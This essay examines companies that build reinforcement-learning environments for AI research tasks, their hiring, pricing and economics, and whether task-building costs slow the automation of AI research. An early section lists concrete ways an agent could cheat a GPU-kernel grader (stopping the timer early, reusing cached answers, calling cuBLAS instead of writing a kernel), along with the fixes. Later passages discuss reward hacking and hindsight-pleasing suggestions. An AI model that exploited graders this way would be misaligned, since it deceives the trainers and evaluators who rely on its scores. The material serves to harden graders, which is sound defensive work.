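Someone has to design each task and find the ways to cheat its grader. The people best able to do this for machine learning research could often be doing research instead. Preference Model, a San Francisco start-up, hires engineers to build environments that teach models machine learning research and engineering. Kourabi and Patel list it as an environment builder alongside Mechanize and Fleet. Its job postings describe the work in some detail.

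### From an idea to a task

Preference Model's job posting for its kernels team, *Member of Technical Staff*, makes one engineer responsible for an environment from start to finish. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a GPU or similar chip. Suppose the engineer wants a task in which the agent must write a fast kernel.

The engineer first chooses a problem. Preference Model wants problems where current models are weak and a recognised reference exists, such as cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines. It also favours designs that yield many tasks. Here the engineer could spread the setup work across several tasks by varying the shape of the matrices, the number format or the chip.

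Next, the code has to run. The container needs a compiler, the right drivers and a profiler (a tool that shows where a program spends its time). The machine also has to give stable timings, since another job on the same GPU could make a good kernel look slow.

The engineer sets a task's difficulty by testing it on the model it is meant to train. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested a mix of tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, so that some stay useful as the model improves. But a task the model never solves may be either very hard or impossible. Even after 128 failed attempts, the model's true pass rate could be as high as 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). One founder's solution was to have a second person attempt the task without seeing the answer, which could take an expert several days for a research task.

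The grader for the kernel seems simple. It compares the agent's output with that of cuBLAS and measures the running time. But an agent could cheat in at least three ways:

- A GPU works in the background, so the program that starts a multiplication can continue before the GPU finishes. A timer that stops too early measures only how long it took to issue the command.
- The kernel can save its answer from the correctness check and return it in the timed run.
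- The agent can call cuBLAS and write no kernel at all.

The engineer can make the timer wait for the GPU, use new matrices in every timed run, check the outputs of those runs too, and keep cuBLAS out of the agent's container. Then the model tries again, and the engineer reads the best-scoring attempts to look for new exploits. Preference Model wants applicants with "an adversarial mindset" and mentions cheating the timer as a danger.

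### Which parts need a machine learning researcher

Getting code to run and isolating a grader are mostly software and security work. Preference Model's *Software Engineer, RL Environments* requires at least four years of software experience but none in machine learning, although the engineer would be responsible for the tasks, rewards, grading and failure analysis. Preference Model's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a separate posting for software engineering tasks, also requires no machine learning background, but the engineer must have a strong sense of where models take shortcuts and be able to tell a real weakness in the model from a fault in the task.

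Preference Model wants researchers to build its machine learning tasks. Its new-graduate posting, *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), gives priority to people with PhDs and publications and requires expert knowledge of an active research area. *Machine Learning Engineer, RL Environments*, which appears to be an earlier version of the posting, listed that knowledge only as "nice to have". The company may have found that it needed more expertise, or it may just have had enough applicants to be more selective.

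Engineers who have run machine learning experiments are more likely to notice when a task rewards a flawed comparison. For example, a task might require an agent to test whether a new optimizer trains a network faster than AdamW. The agent could spend all its experiments tuning the new optimizer and leave AdamW on its default settings. The code would run and the measured gain would be real, but the conclusion could still be wrong because AdamW might have gained as much from the same tuning. A good software engineer could easily miss this, while someone who has run such comparisons would probably expect it and make the grader use a well-tuned AdamW.

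Researchers are also better able to judge whether a problem is worth including, whether a competent person would use the baseline, and how large a gain must be to matter. They can make these judgments without writing the container.

### Pay, funding and Karotte

The new-graduate posting offers $165,000 to $200,000 a year. A recruiter's listing for Preference Model offers experienced machine learning engineers $200,000 to $350,000, and another Preference Model listing offers research engineers the same range. The research engineers train models on the company's environments to check quality and find gaps, and they don't need a PhD. All of these jobs also come with equity.

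Preference Model's April 2026 job posting, *Machine Learning Engineer, RL Environments*, requires engineers to turn ideas from papers and tutorials into tasks. It also requires them to "meet throughput expectations", so the company evidently cares how many tasks each engineer produces.

The postings describe a founding team with experience on Anthropic's data team. Preference Model's website lists Anthropic and the payments company Stripe as previous employers of its chief executive, Jennifer Zhou. The other founder, Ning Cao, came from Datology, and an early employee, Tom Macie, also worked at Anthropic.

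The company came out of stealth on October 7, 2026 with $16 million in seed funding led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its profile on the jobs site Simplify, *Preference Model*, lists the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li, Ian Goodfellow and Julian Schrittwieser as investors and gives a staff size of 11 to 50.

At the same time, Preference Model released Karotte, an open-source framework for building environments that resist reward hacking. Its design assumes that the agent will attack the reward function and the grader, and its sandbox is restrictive by default. This should prevent some accidents, because engineers have to open access deliberately instead of remembering to close it, but they still have to recognize for themselves problems such as AdamW needing tuning.

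Karotte's makers claim more than a million evaluation runs and revenue of $15 million in a month. A million runs would show that people use the framework, but not that its graders are sound, because an unnoticed exploit is recorded as a success. The revenue would be remarkable, since it is almost as much as the company's entire seed round, three times the monthly average implied by the estimate for Fleet, and at least $300,000 per employee. At $2,000 per task, the company would have to sell 7,500 tasks to earn that much. Much higher prices or several large contracts in the same month could explain the figure. Simplify's profile has no revenue figure to compare it with.

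Preference Model also has an obvious interest in how it describes the field to applicants. In its April posting, the company calls a lack of good environments "the present bottleneck", and in its software engineering posting it says more bluntly, "The bottleneck isn't compute; it's training data." If several frontier labs are customers, as the company says, that is evidence that its environments are useful, but not that labs have compute to spare.

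### Full-time experts or better quality control

Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize think cheap tasks waste compute, so they expect labs to move from low-paid contractors and automatic generators to full-time experts who spend months learning a domain and craft each task individually. This forecast also comes from a company with a commercial interest in it, since Mechanize sells training tasks.

One founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and expert prompting matter more than machine learning skill when creating tasks. A neolab researcher they interviewed thought that a heavy user of Claude Code might know the limits of current models better than an AI researcher does. Another founder said that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Contractors may lose interest or hand in something that a language model wrote.

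These views conflict less than they seem to. The founder was talking about tasks in general, and someone building an accounting task needs to know accounting more than machine learning. In a research-engineering task, the domain is machine learning, so both views imply hiring people who know it. The complaints about contractors also support Mechanize's case, since a permanent employee who has worked on the same problems for months should need less supervision.

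The remaining disagreement is over whether labs are short of experts or of checking. A lab that is short of experts should pay more to hire them. But if the shortage is in checking, hiring more builders mostly lengthens the queue of doubtful tasks, and the best people should spend their time reviewing. The founder's experience probably applies less well to research tasks, though, because people with machine learning PhDs have many other well-paid options. For these tasks, the reviewers have to come from the same small group as the builders.

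### Why labs build research tasks in-house

A founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". They give three reasons: labs avoid paying the seller's margin, keep their training priorities secret, and already have expertise in some domains, including AI research.

Secrecy matters more for research tasks than for most others. An order for a thousand spreadsheet tasks reveals only that a lab wants its model to use spreadsheets, but a task based on a problem the lab's researchers faced last month might contain unpublished methods and part of the training code. An outside builder who works from papers and tutorials can't make that task unless the lab shares the material. The lab would also want exclusive rights, which cost four to five times the ordinary price.

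The lab's researchers also know which problems slow them down, and they have code that already runs on the lab's machines. Their past experiments can become tasks with known results, including negative results, which published papers seldom report.

Even so, labs have reasons to buy tasks. Suppliers such as Mercor and Surge can put many people on a project faster than a lab can hire them. Investors are also funding outside builders. Bespoke Labs, which builds simulated companies for agents to practise in, has raised $40 million, partly from people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Labs could sensibly buy tasks that need only public knowledge and build in-house those that would reveal confidential information to a supplier.

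### What an engineer's time is worth

A lab that moves a researcher to task building pays the same salary as before. What it loses is the research. If that research would have been worth $V$ per month and the researcher builds $m$ tasks per month, the opportunity cost of each task is

$$\frac{V}{m}$$

For a new employee who would not otherwise have worked at the lab, the cost is salary divided by $m$. The middle of Preference Model's range for experienced engineers is $275,000 a year, or about $22,900 a month before equity and benefits. The building rates and research values below are only illustrations:

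| Tasks built per month | New employee, salary only | Researcher whose work is worth 3 times that salary | Researcher whose work is worth 10 times that salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $11,500 | $34,400 | $115,000 |
| 10 | $2,300 | $6,900 | $22,900 |
| 50 | $460 | $1,400 | $4,600 |

If a comparable task costs $2,000 to buy, the researcher in the third column would have to build more than 34 a month to make building worthwhile, and the new employee would have to build about 12. So the lab should usually hire builders or buy tasks rather than use its researchers, except when a task depends on something only the researchers know.

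The same arithmetic applies to sellers. At $2,000 per task, an engineer has to produce about 12 tasks a month to cover a salary of $275,000, or four if the company sells each task to three labs. At $200 per task, those numbers rise to 115 and 38. An engineer who spends weeks on a research task can't produce nearly that many, so either such tasks sell for well above the usual range or each design yields many tasks.

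How much building time matters also depends on what the task costs to run. Building time costs $6,900, more than twice the cost of the tokens and GPU time for 320 rollouts of the one-hour task priced earlier ($2,525). For the eight-GPU task ($58,500), it is about a tenth of the total.

$V$ is the hardest number to estimate. An employer presumably expects a researcher's work to be worth more than their salary, but a researcher who stops running experiments also frees up GPUs. If compute is scarce, colleagues will use those GPUs, and the lab loses only the difference in value between the abandoned experiments and the ones that replace them. That difference might be small for an average project but enormous if the researcher had an unusually good idea.

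When a lab buys tasks from a start-up, the field as a whole still loses research time, because a PhD graduate who builds tasks at the start-up isn't doing research at a lab.

### When agents do most of the building

At ten tasks a month, each task takes 16 hours of a 160-hour working month. Suppose that agents now do the building and the researcher only reviews the results. If a review takes $r$ hours and a share $y$ of the tasks pass, the researcher spends $r/y$ hours for each usable task. With research worth three times the salary, an hour costs about $430:

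| Human work | Share of tasks that pass | Hours per usable task | Usable tasks per month | Opportunity cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build by hand | – | 16 | 10 | $6,900 |
| 4-hour review | 50% | 8 | 20 | $3,400 |
| 2-hour review | 67% | 3 | 53 | $1,300 |
| 1-hour review | 90% | 1.1 | 144 | $480 |

The agents' tokens add little to the cost, perhaps $85 per attempt at the rates estimated for RSI-Forge. Once agents do the building, making them faster barely lowers the cost, which depends on how long a careful review takes and how often the agents get the task right. This is close to what the interviewees said about quality control. Cutting the review short would lower the costs in the table but let more loopholes into training.

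Better agents also raise the value of the reviewer's time. If they let a researcher get three times as much research done, an hour of review costs three times as much, and the two-hour review comes to $3,900 per usable task. The cost of review therefore falls by much less than the hours do.

Agents now do quite a lot of the coding involved in building tasks at Preference Model. In its job posting for software engineering tasks, the company expects engineers to "direct coding agents heavily" and to recognise when the agents are failing in subtle ways. It says that engineers wrote every line by hand five years ago and no longer do. But it doesn't say what share of the work agents do, and writing code is only one part of building a task.

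Research projects have gone further, with agents building all of the environments in RSI-Forge and Scientist World. Human review gives some idea of $y$, but only for easier tasks. Reviewers accepted 96% of the Kaggle tasks that MLExpert's pipeline sent them, but those tasks came with a question and a metric, whereas RSI-Forge's agents had to choose both. Wang and colleagues did not turn the experts' ratings of the results into a pass rate, so we can still only guess which row of the table applies to research tasks.

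## Whether these costs slow the automation of AI research

The argument that these costs must slow the automation of AI research combines three claims: environments cost a lot of money, building and using them delays each new generation of agents, and agents can't become better at research than graders can recognise, which would cap their ability. Each claim needs its own test, because a lab with plenty of money may still have to wait for tasks, and a lab that gets its tasks on time may find that none of them teach judgement.

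### The bill against the compute budget

Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments in a year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's compute for research and development, which they give as a projected $19 billion for 2026, about double the 2025 figure. The $1 billion is about 5% of that, but Anthropic is smaller than OpenAI. If its research compute cost a third as much as OpenAI's, the share would be 16%. Machine learning research would account for only part of the $1 billion, which would cover environments of every kind, including spreadsheets and imitation websites.

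Buying tasks is also the smaller part of the cost once experiments get large. Suppose that a lab trains on 10,000 research tasks, a number chosen only for illustration, with the 320 rollouts per task and the prices used earlier:

| Each rollout | Cost of running 10,000 tasks | Share of $19 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One hour on a seventh of a GPU | $25 million | 0.1% |
| Eight hours on eight GPUs | $585 million | 3% |
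| 20 experiments of 65 H100-hours each | $11.4 billion | 60% |

Even at $20,000 per task, building all 10,000 would cost $200 million, or 1% of the $19 billion. So money only slightly limits training with small experiments, but it severely limits training with experiments of the size that language model researchers often run. A lab can avoid the costs in the bottom row by using fewer tasks, fewer rollouts or smaller models, and the methods for doing so are good enough that I expect no lab to pay the full amount.

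### Competition for the same GPUs

The more serious version of the claim about money is that training agents uses GPUs that researchers need. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which has to divide its GPUs between training agents and its researchers' work.

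*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes rules for disclosing how labs use their compute. It groups experiments on algorithms, the training of more capable models and the rollouts used in that training into one category, capabilities work. This grouping makes economic sense because an H100 running an agent's practice experiment can't run a researcher's experiment at the same time. The paper's example of a lab that spends about two-thirds of its compute on capabilities work is hypothetical, and real figures are scarce. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, Anthropic reported that 6% of its research and development compute went to safety in one week of July 2026, but this figure doesn't show how much of the rest went to training rollouts.

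Practice tasks compete only partly with research for computing hardware. Small experiments can run on older or cheaper chips. AceGRPO, for example, ran its scripts on consumer GPUs. And if a practice task comes from a problem the lab actually has, a good rollout is also a research result. But a task that needs eight current GPUs for a day competes directly with research.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the lab gets back. Suppose that research output is

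$$R = \sqrt{L \times C}$$

where $L$ is research labour, including the work of agents, and $C$ is the compute for research experiments. If the lab moves 10% of $C$ to training agents, output falls by about 5%, and an 11% increase in effective labour makes up for it. If it moves half, labour has to double. Better agents could plausibly repay either of these, and they go on repaying after the training ends. The square root assumes that labour can stand in for compute fairly easily, however. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test and researchers already have more ideas than GPUs, losing 10% of the compute loses 10% of the output, and no number of clever agents gets it back.

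### How much labour it takes to double progress

Several people have estimated how far labour can replace compute by asking how much faster researchers would have to work for AI progress to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the steps:

1. AI capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve by more than twice as fast to double the total. (If the two had contributed equally, software progress would have to triple.) Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
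2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. With the square-root formula and fixed compute, labour has to rise by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. After some months at double speed, Cotra guesses, the figure is about 10 times.

Other estimates of the productivity gain needed to double progress differ a lot. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the gain at around 5-fold and says a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project implies about 8-fold. It also quotes Anthropic as estimating that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain Anthropic had observed, or about 40-fold if the observed gain was 4-fold. The article is sceptical of this and expects a 40-fold speedup to do much more than double progress.

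To see how much the disagreement matters, assume that the pace of progress is proportional to labour raised to some power, with compute fixed:

| Estimate | Labour speedup that doubles progress | Implied power | Pace if labour speeds up 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5× | 0.43 | 2.7× |
| AI Futures Project | 8× | 0.33 | 2.2× |
| Cotra, after some months | 10× | 0.30 | 2.0× |
| Anthropic | 40× | 0.19 | 1.5× |

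The last two columns are my arithmetic, and a single power is a crude summary of the models behind these numbers. All four rows assume that labour can partly replace compute and that returns diminish strongly. None of them is a measurement. The closest thing to a check is a self-report from Anthropic's staff, who told the company they were getting about 12 times as much done with internal models. Cotra notes that this is close to the 10 times that doubled progress would require. But people are bad at estimating this. When Anthropic's researchers gave a median of 4 times in March 2026, the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

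### What faster task building does to the cycle

Now take the claim about delay. Suppose a new generation of agents takes six months, three of them spent building tasks and three on everything else. If agents make task building ten times faster, it takes 0.3 months, and the cycle falls to 3.3 months. That is a speedup of 1.8 times, not 10. In general, if building takes a share $f$ of the cycle and becomes $s$ times faster, the cycle speeds up by

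$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

which can never exceed $1/(1-f)$, or 2 in this example. The discussion of a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, has the same arithmetic for programming. If half of the work was something other than coding and nothing can replace that half, no speedup in coding can more than double the output.

The rest of the cycle then matters more. Suppose it includes the 75 days that 300 updates take when each one waits for a six-hour rollout, and overlapping the rollouts cuts that to 12.5 days:

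| Change | Building | Everything else | Whole cycle | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | – |
| Building 10 times faster | 0.3 | 3 | 3.3 | 1.8× |
| Building takes no time | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2× |
| Building 10 times faster and rollouts overlapped | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | about 5× |

This assumes that the lab builds its tasks before doing anything else. A sensible lab would build them while the next model is still in pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text). If the two stages overlap completely and each takes three months, they take three months in total, and building tasks faster doesn't shorten the cycle. Complete overlap isn't possible, because tasks have to be hard for the new model but not impossible, and nobody can check that before the model exists. I'd guess that most of the delay comes from testing the tasks on the new model and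 fixing them.

Some evidence suggests that task supply holds labs back more than money does. One founder told Barber and Denain that the main limit on the company's revenue was how fast it could make more tasks of the required quality, so customers were willing to pay for more tasks than it could supply. This supports the delay claim, though a founder has a strong incentive to overstate demand.

### Whether progress has slowed

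AI progress sped up as labs came to rely on reinforcement learning, whereas we might expect it to have slowed if building environments were a serious constraint. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before. It places the change in April 2024, which roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and the turn to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models.

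The comparison of models with similar pretraining is more direct. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
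| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with about the same loss, and GPT-4.5 scored below both reasoning models despite a much lower loss. Most of the difference must come from later training, so good training tasks are extremely valuable. These results are weaker evidence that expensive tasks aren't a bottleneck, because o1 trained on cheap tasks, namely mathematics and coding problems with answers that a program can check. The gains are little evidence of how fast labs can make tasks whose experiments take hours.

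More recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and guessed that AI's help with research was. According to Globaia, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the index before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

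METR also saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. Environments are presumably part of the data, so this is evidence against a severe delay at one leading lab. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and readers can't check its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

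Acceleration alone can't show whether the cost of environments slows the automation of AI research, because progress could have doubled and still be slower than it would have been with unlimited free tasks. The evidence does rule out the stronger claim that this cost stops AI from speeding up AI research.

### How well current models do AI research

Models are now very good at improving a metric that someone else has chosen. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude must speed up a small model's training code while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 reached about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

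In a larger project, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The measure was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models. (The price also shows why a lab can't train on many projects of this size. At 320 attempts each, a hundred of them would cost $576 million, about as much as running 10,000 of the eight-GPU tasks.)

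Results are similar on tasks made from papers. Lu and colleagues had frontier models attempt ten of the less compute-intensive environments in Scientist World. The models beat the paper's method in 84% of attempts when they started from its code, and in 74% when they had to design a method from scratch. Using more compute hardly helped, since hours of compute and number of turns explained 2% or less of the variation in scores. In RSI-Forge, Wang and colleagues found that models outperformed the reproduced method in 68 of 120 environments, and 95% of the successful attempts involved more than tuning parameters. The weaker models explored less and more often accepted gains smaller than the standard error.

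Anthropic's estimates of the overall speedup have also risen. Mowshowitz cites at least 1.5 times in the system card (the safety and capability report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in the later card for Haiku. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

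Agents still don't run the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their research AI performs. According to Globaia's account of the figures, Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August, where leading means that it did most of a task from a high-level request and a person approved the result. No part of the work was fully automatic. METR judged that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

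### The case for a cap

The argument for a cap on automation is that agents learn what a grader can score, and much of research is expensive or impossible to score. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine how quickly AI affects society.

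*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* offers a related explanation. Its author, who has read many transcripts of models at work, guesses that models do best on tasks close to their training data and on tasks where they can make a change, see the score and try again. Tasks of the second kind are probably easier for a model anyway, so training may not be the whole reason. If so, better environments would narrow the gap but not close it.

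Inside labs, AI still lags on the decisions for which graders are hardest to write. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals, in engineering as well as research. In Epoch AI's ratings of 62 research and engineering tasks, as Globaia summarises them, AI leads on writing code and launching runs, while people still decide what to work on and how to allocate compute.

One reply is that agents can build their own environments, and automated builders already turn most of the papers they attempt into working tasks. This answers the claim about delay much better than the concern about which kinds of tasks get built. RSI-Forge accepts only papers whose metric a script can compute, so more automation produces more tasks of the kind that agents already do well. Lu and colleagues warn that a world of prescribed approaches would train "executors rather than scientists".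 Their ratings of how much freedom each of their tasks allows cover almost the whole range, but even the freest task has a fixed definition of success.

Skills learned on software and mathematics may carry over to research. Debugging and careful measurement surely do, but there is less evidence that judgement does, and some evidence suggests it doesn't. A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but that training on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities. Even within Scientist World, the models that were best at improving a method often weren't the best at inventing one.

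I think the strongest reply is that a lab's own research can supply the missing tasks. Anthropic took 129 real sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed a model only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second model, which knew how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. Anthropic used this as a test, but it could also be a training task. It would require no new experiments, and the grader would already know how each session turned out. A lab with thousands of agents at work would also keep producing new sessions to use.

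This method has obvious weaknesses. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so the 64% figure doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than its users. The judging model also has to predict what would have followed from a step that nobody took, and an agent in training could learn to suggest whatever sounds wise in hindsight. Choosing a next step is also a much smaller decision than choosing which problem deserves a year of work. Still, the method scores something that looked impossible to score, and it costs almost nothing.

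A cap on judgement might also matter less than it seems. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that people may end up doing only the few percent of the work that sets direction. If that share is 5% and the rest takes no human time, a researcher could direct up to 20 times as much work. But the extra work would still need GPUs for experiments, so compute would quickly limit output.

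### What each side would expect to observe

The three claims make different predictions:

| Claim | If the costs slow automation | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Training rollouts take a growing share of research compute, and researchers get fewer GPU-hours | The share stays small as compute budgets grow |
| Delay | Labs have new models ready for training but too few tasks that suit them | Agents build and repair tasks within days, and the time between generations falls |
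| Cap | AI leads more of the coding each month but hardly any of the decisions about what to study | AI starts to lead those decisions too, including on problems unlike its training tasks |

Task prices are a poor guide to whether good tasks are scarce. Scarcity would raise them, but Erdil and colleagues expect them to rise anyway because each task will use more compute and warrant more care.

The overall pace of progress in 2027 will be more informative. According to Globaia, forecasters at the AI Futures Project calculate that if the recent speedup was a one-time jump, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, their model predicts four to five years' worth. METR's data fit both possibilities. A one-time jump would be consistent with agents having learned most of what they can from cheap graders, though a shortage of compute would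 look much the same to outside observers.

Outsiders would need to know how labs use their GPUs to tell those two apart. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs disclose their compute use every two weeks, but their scheme groups training rollouts with evaluations and internal coding agents. If labs separately reported the compute used for experiments that agents run during training, outsiders could see directly whether that training is taking compute away from research.
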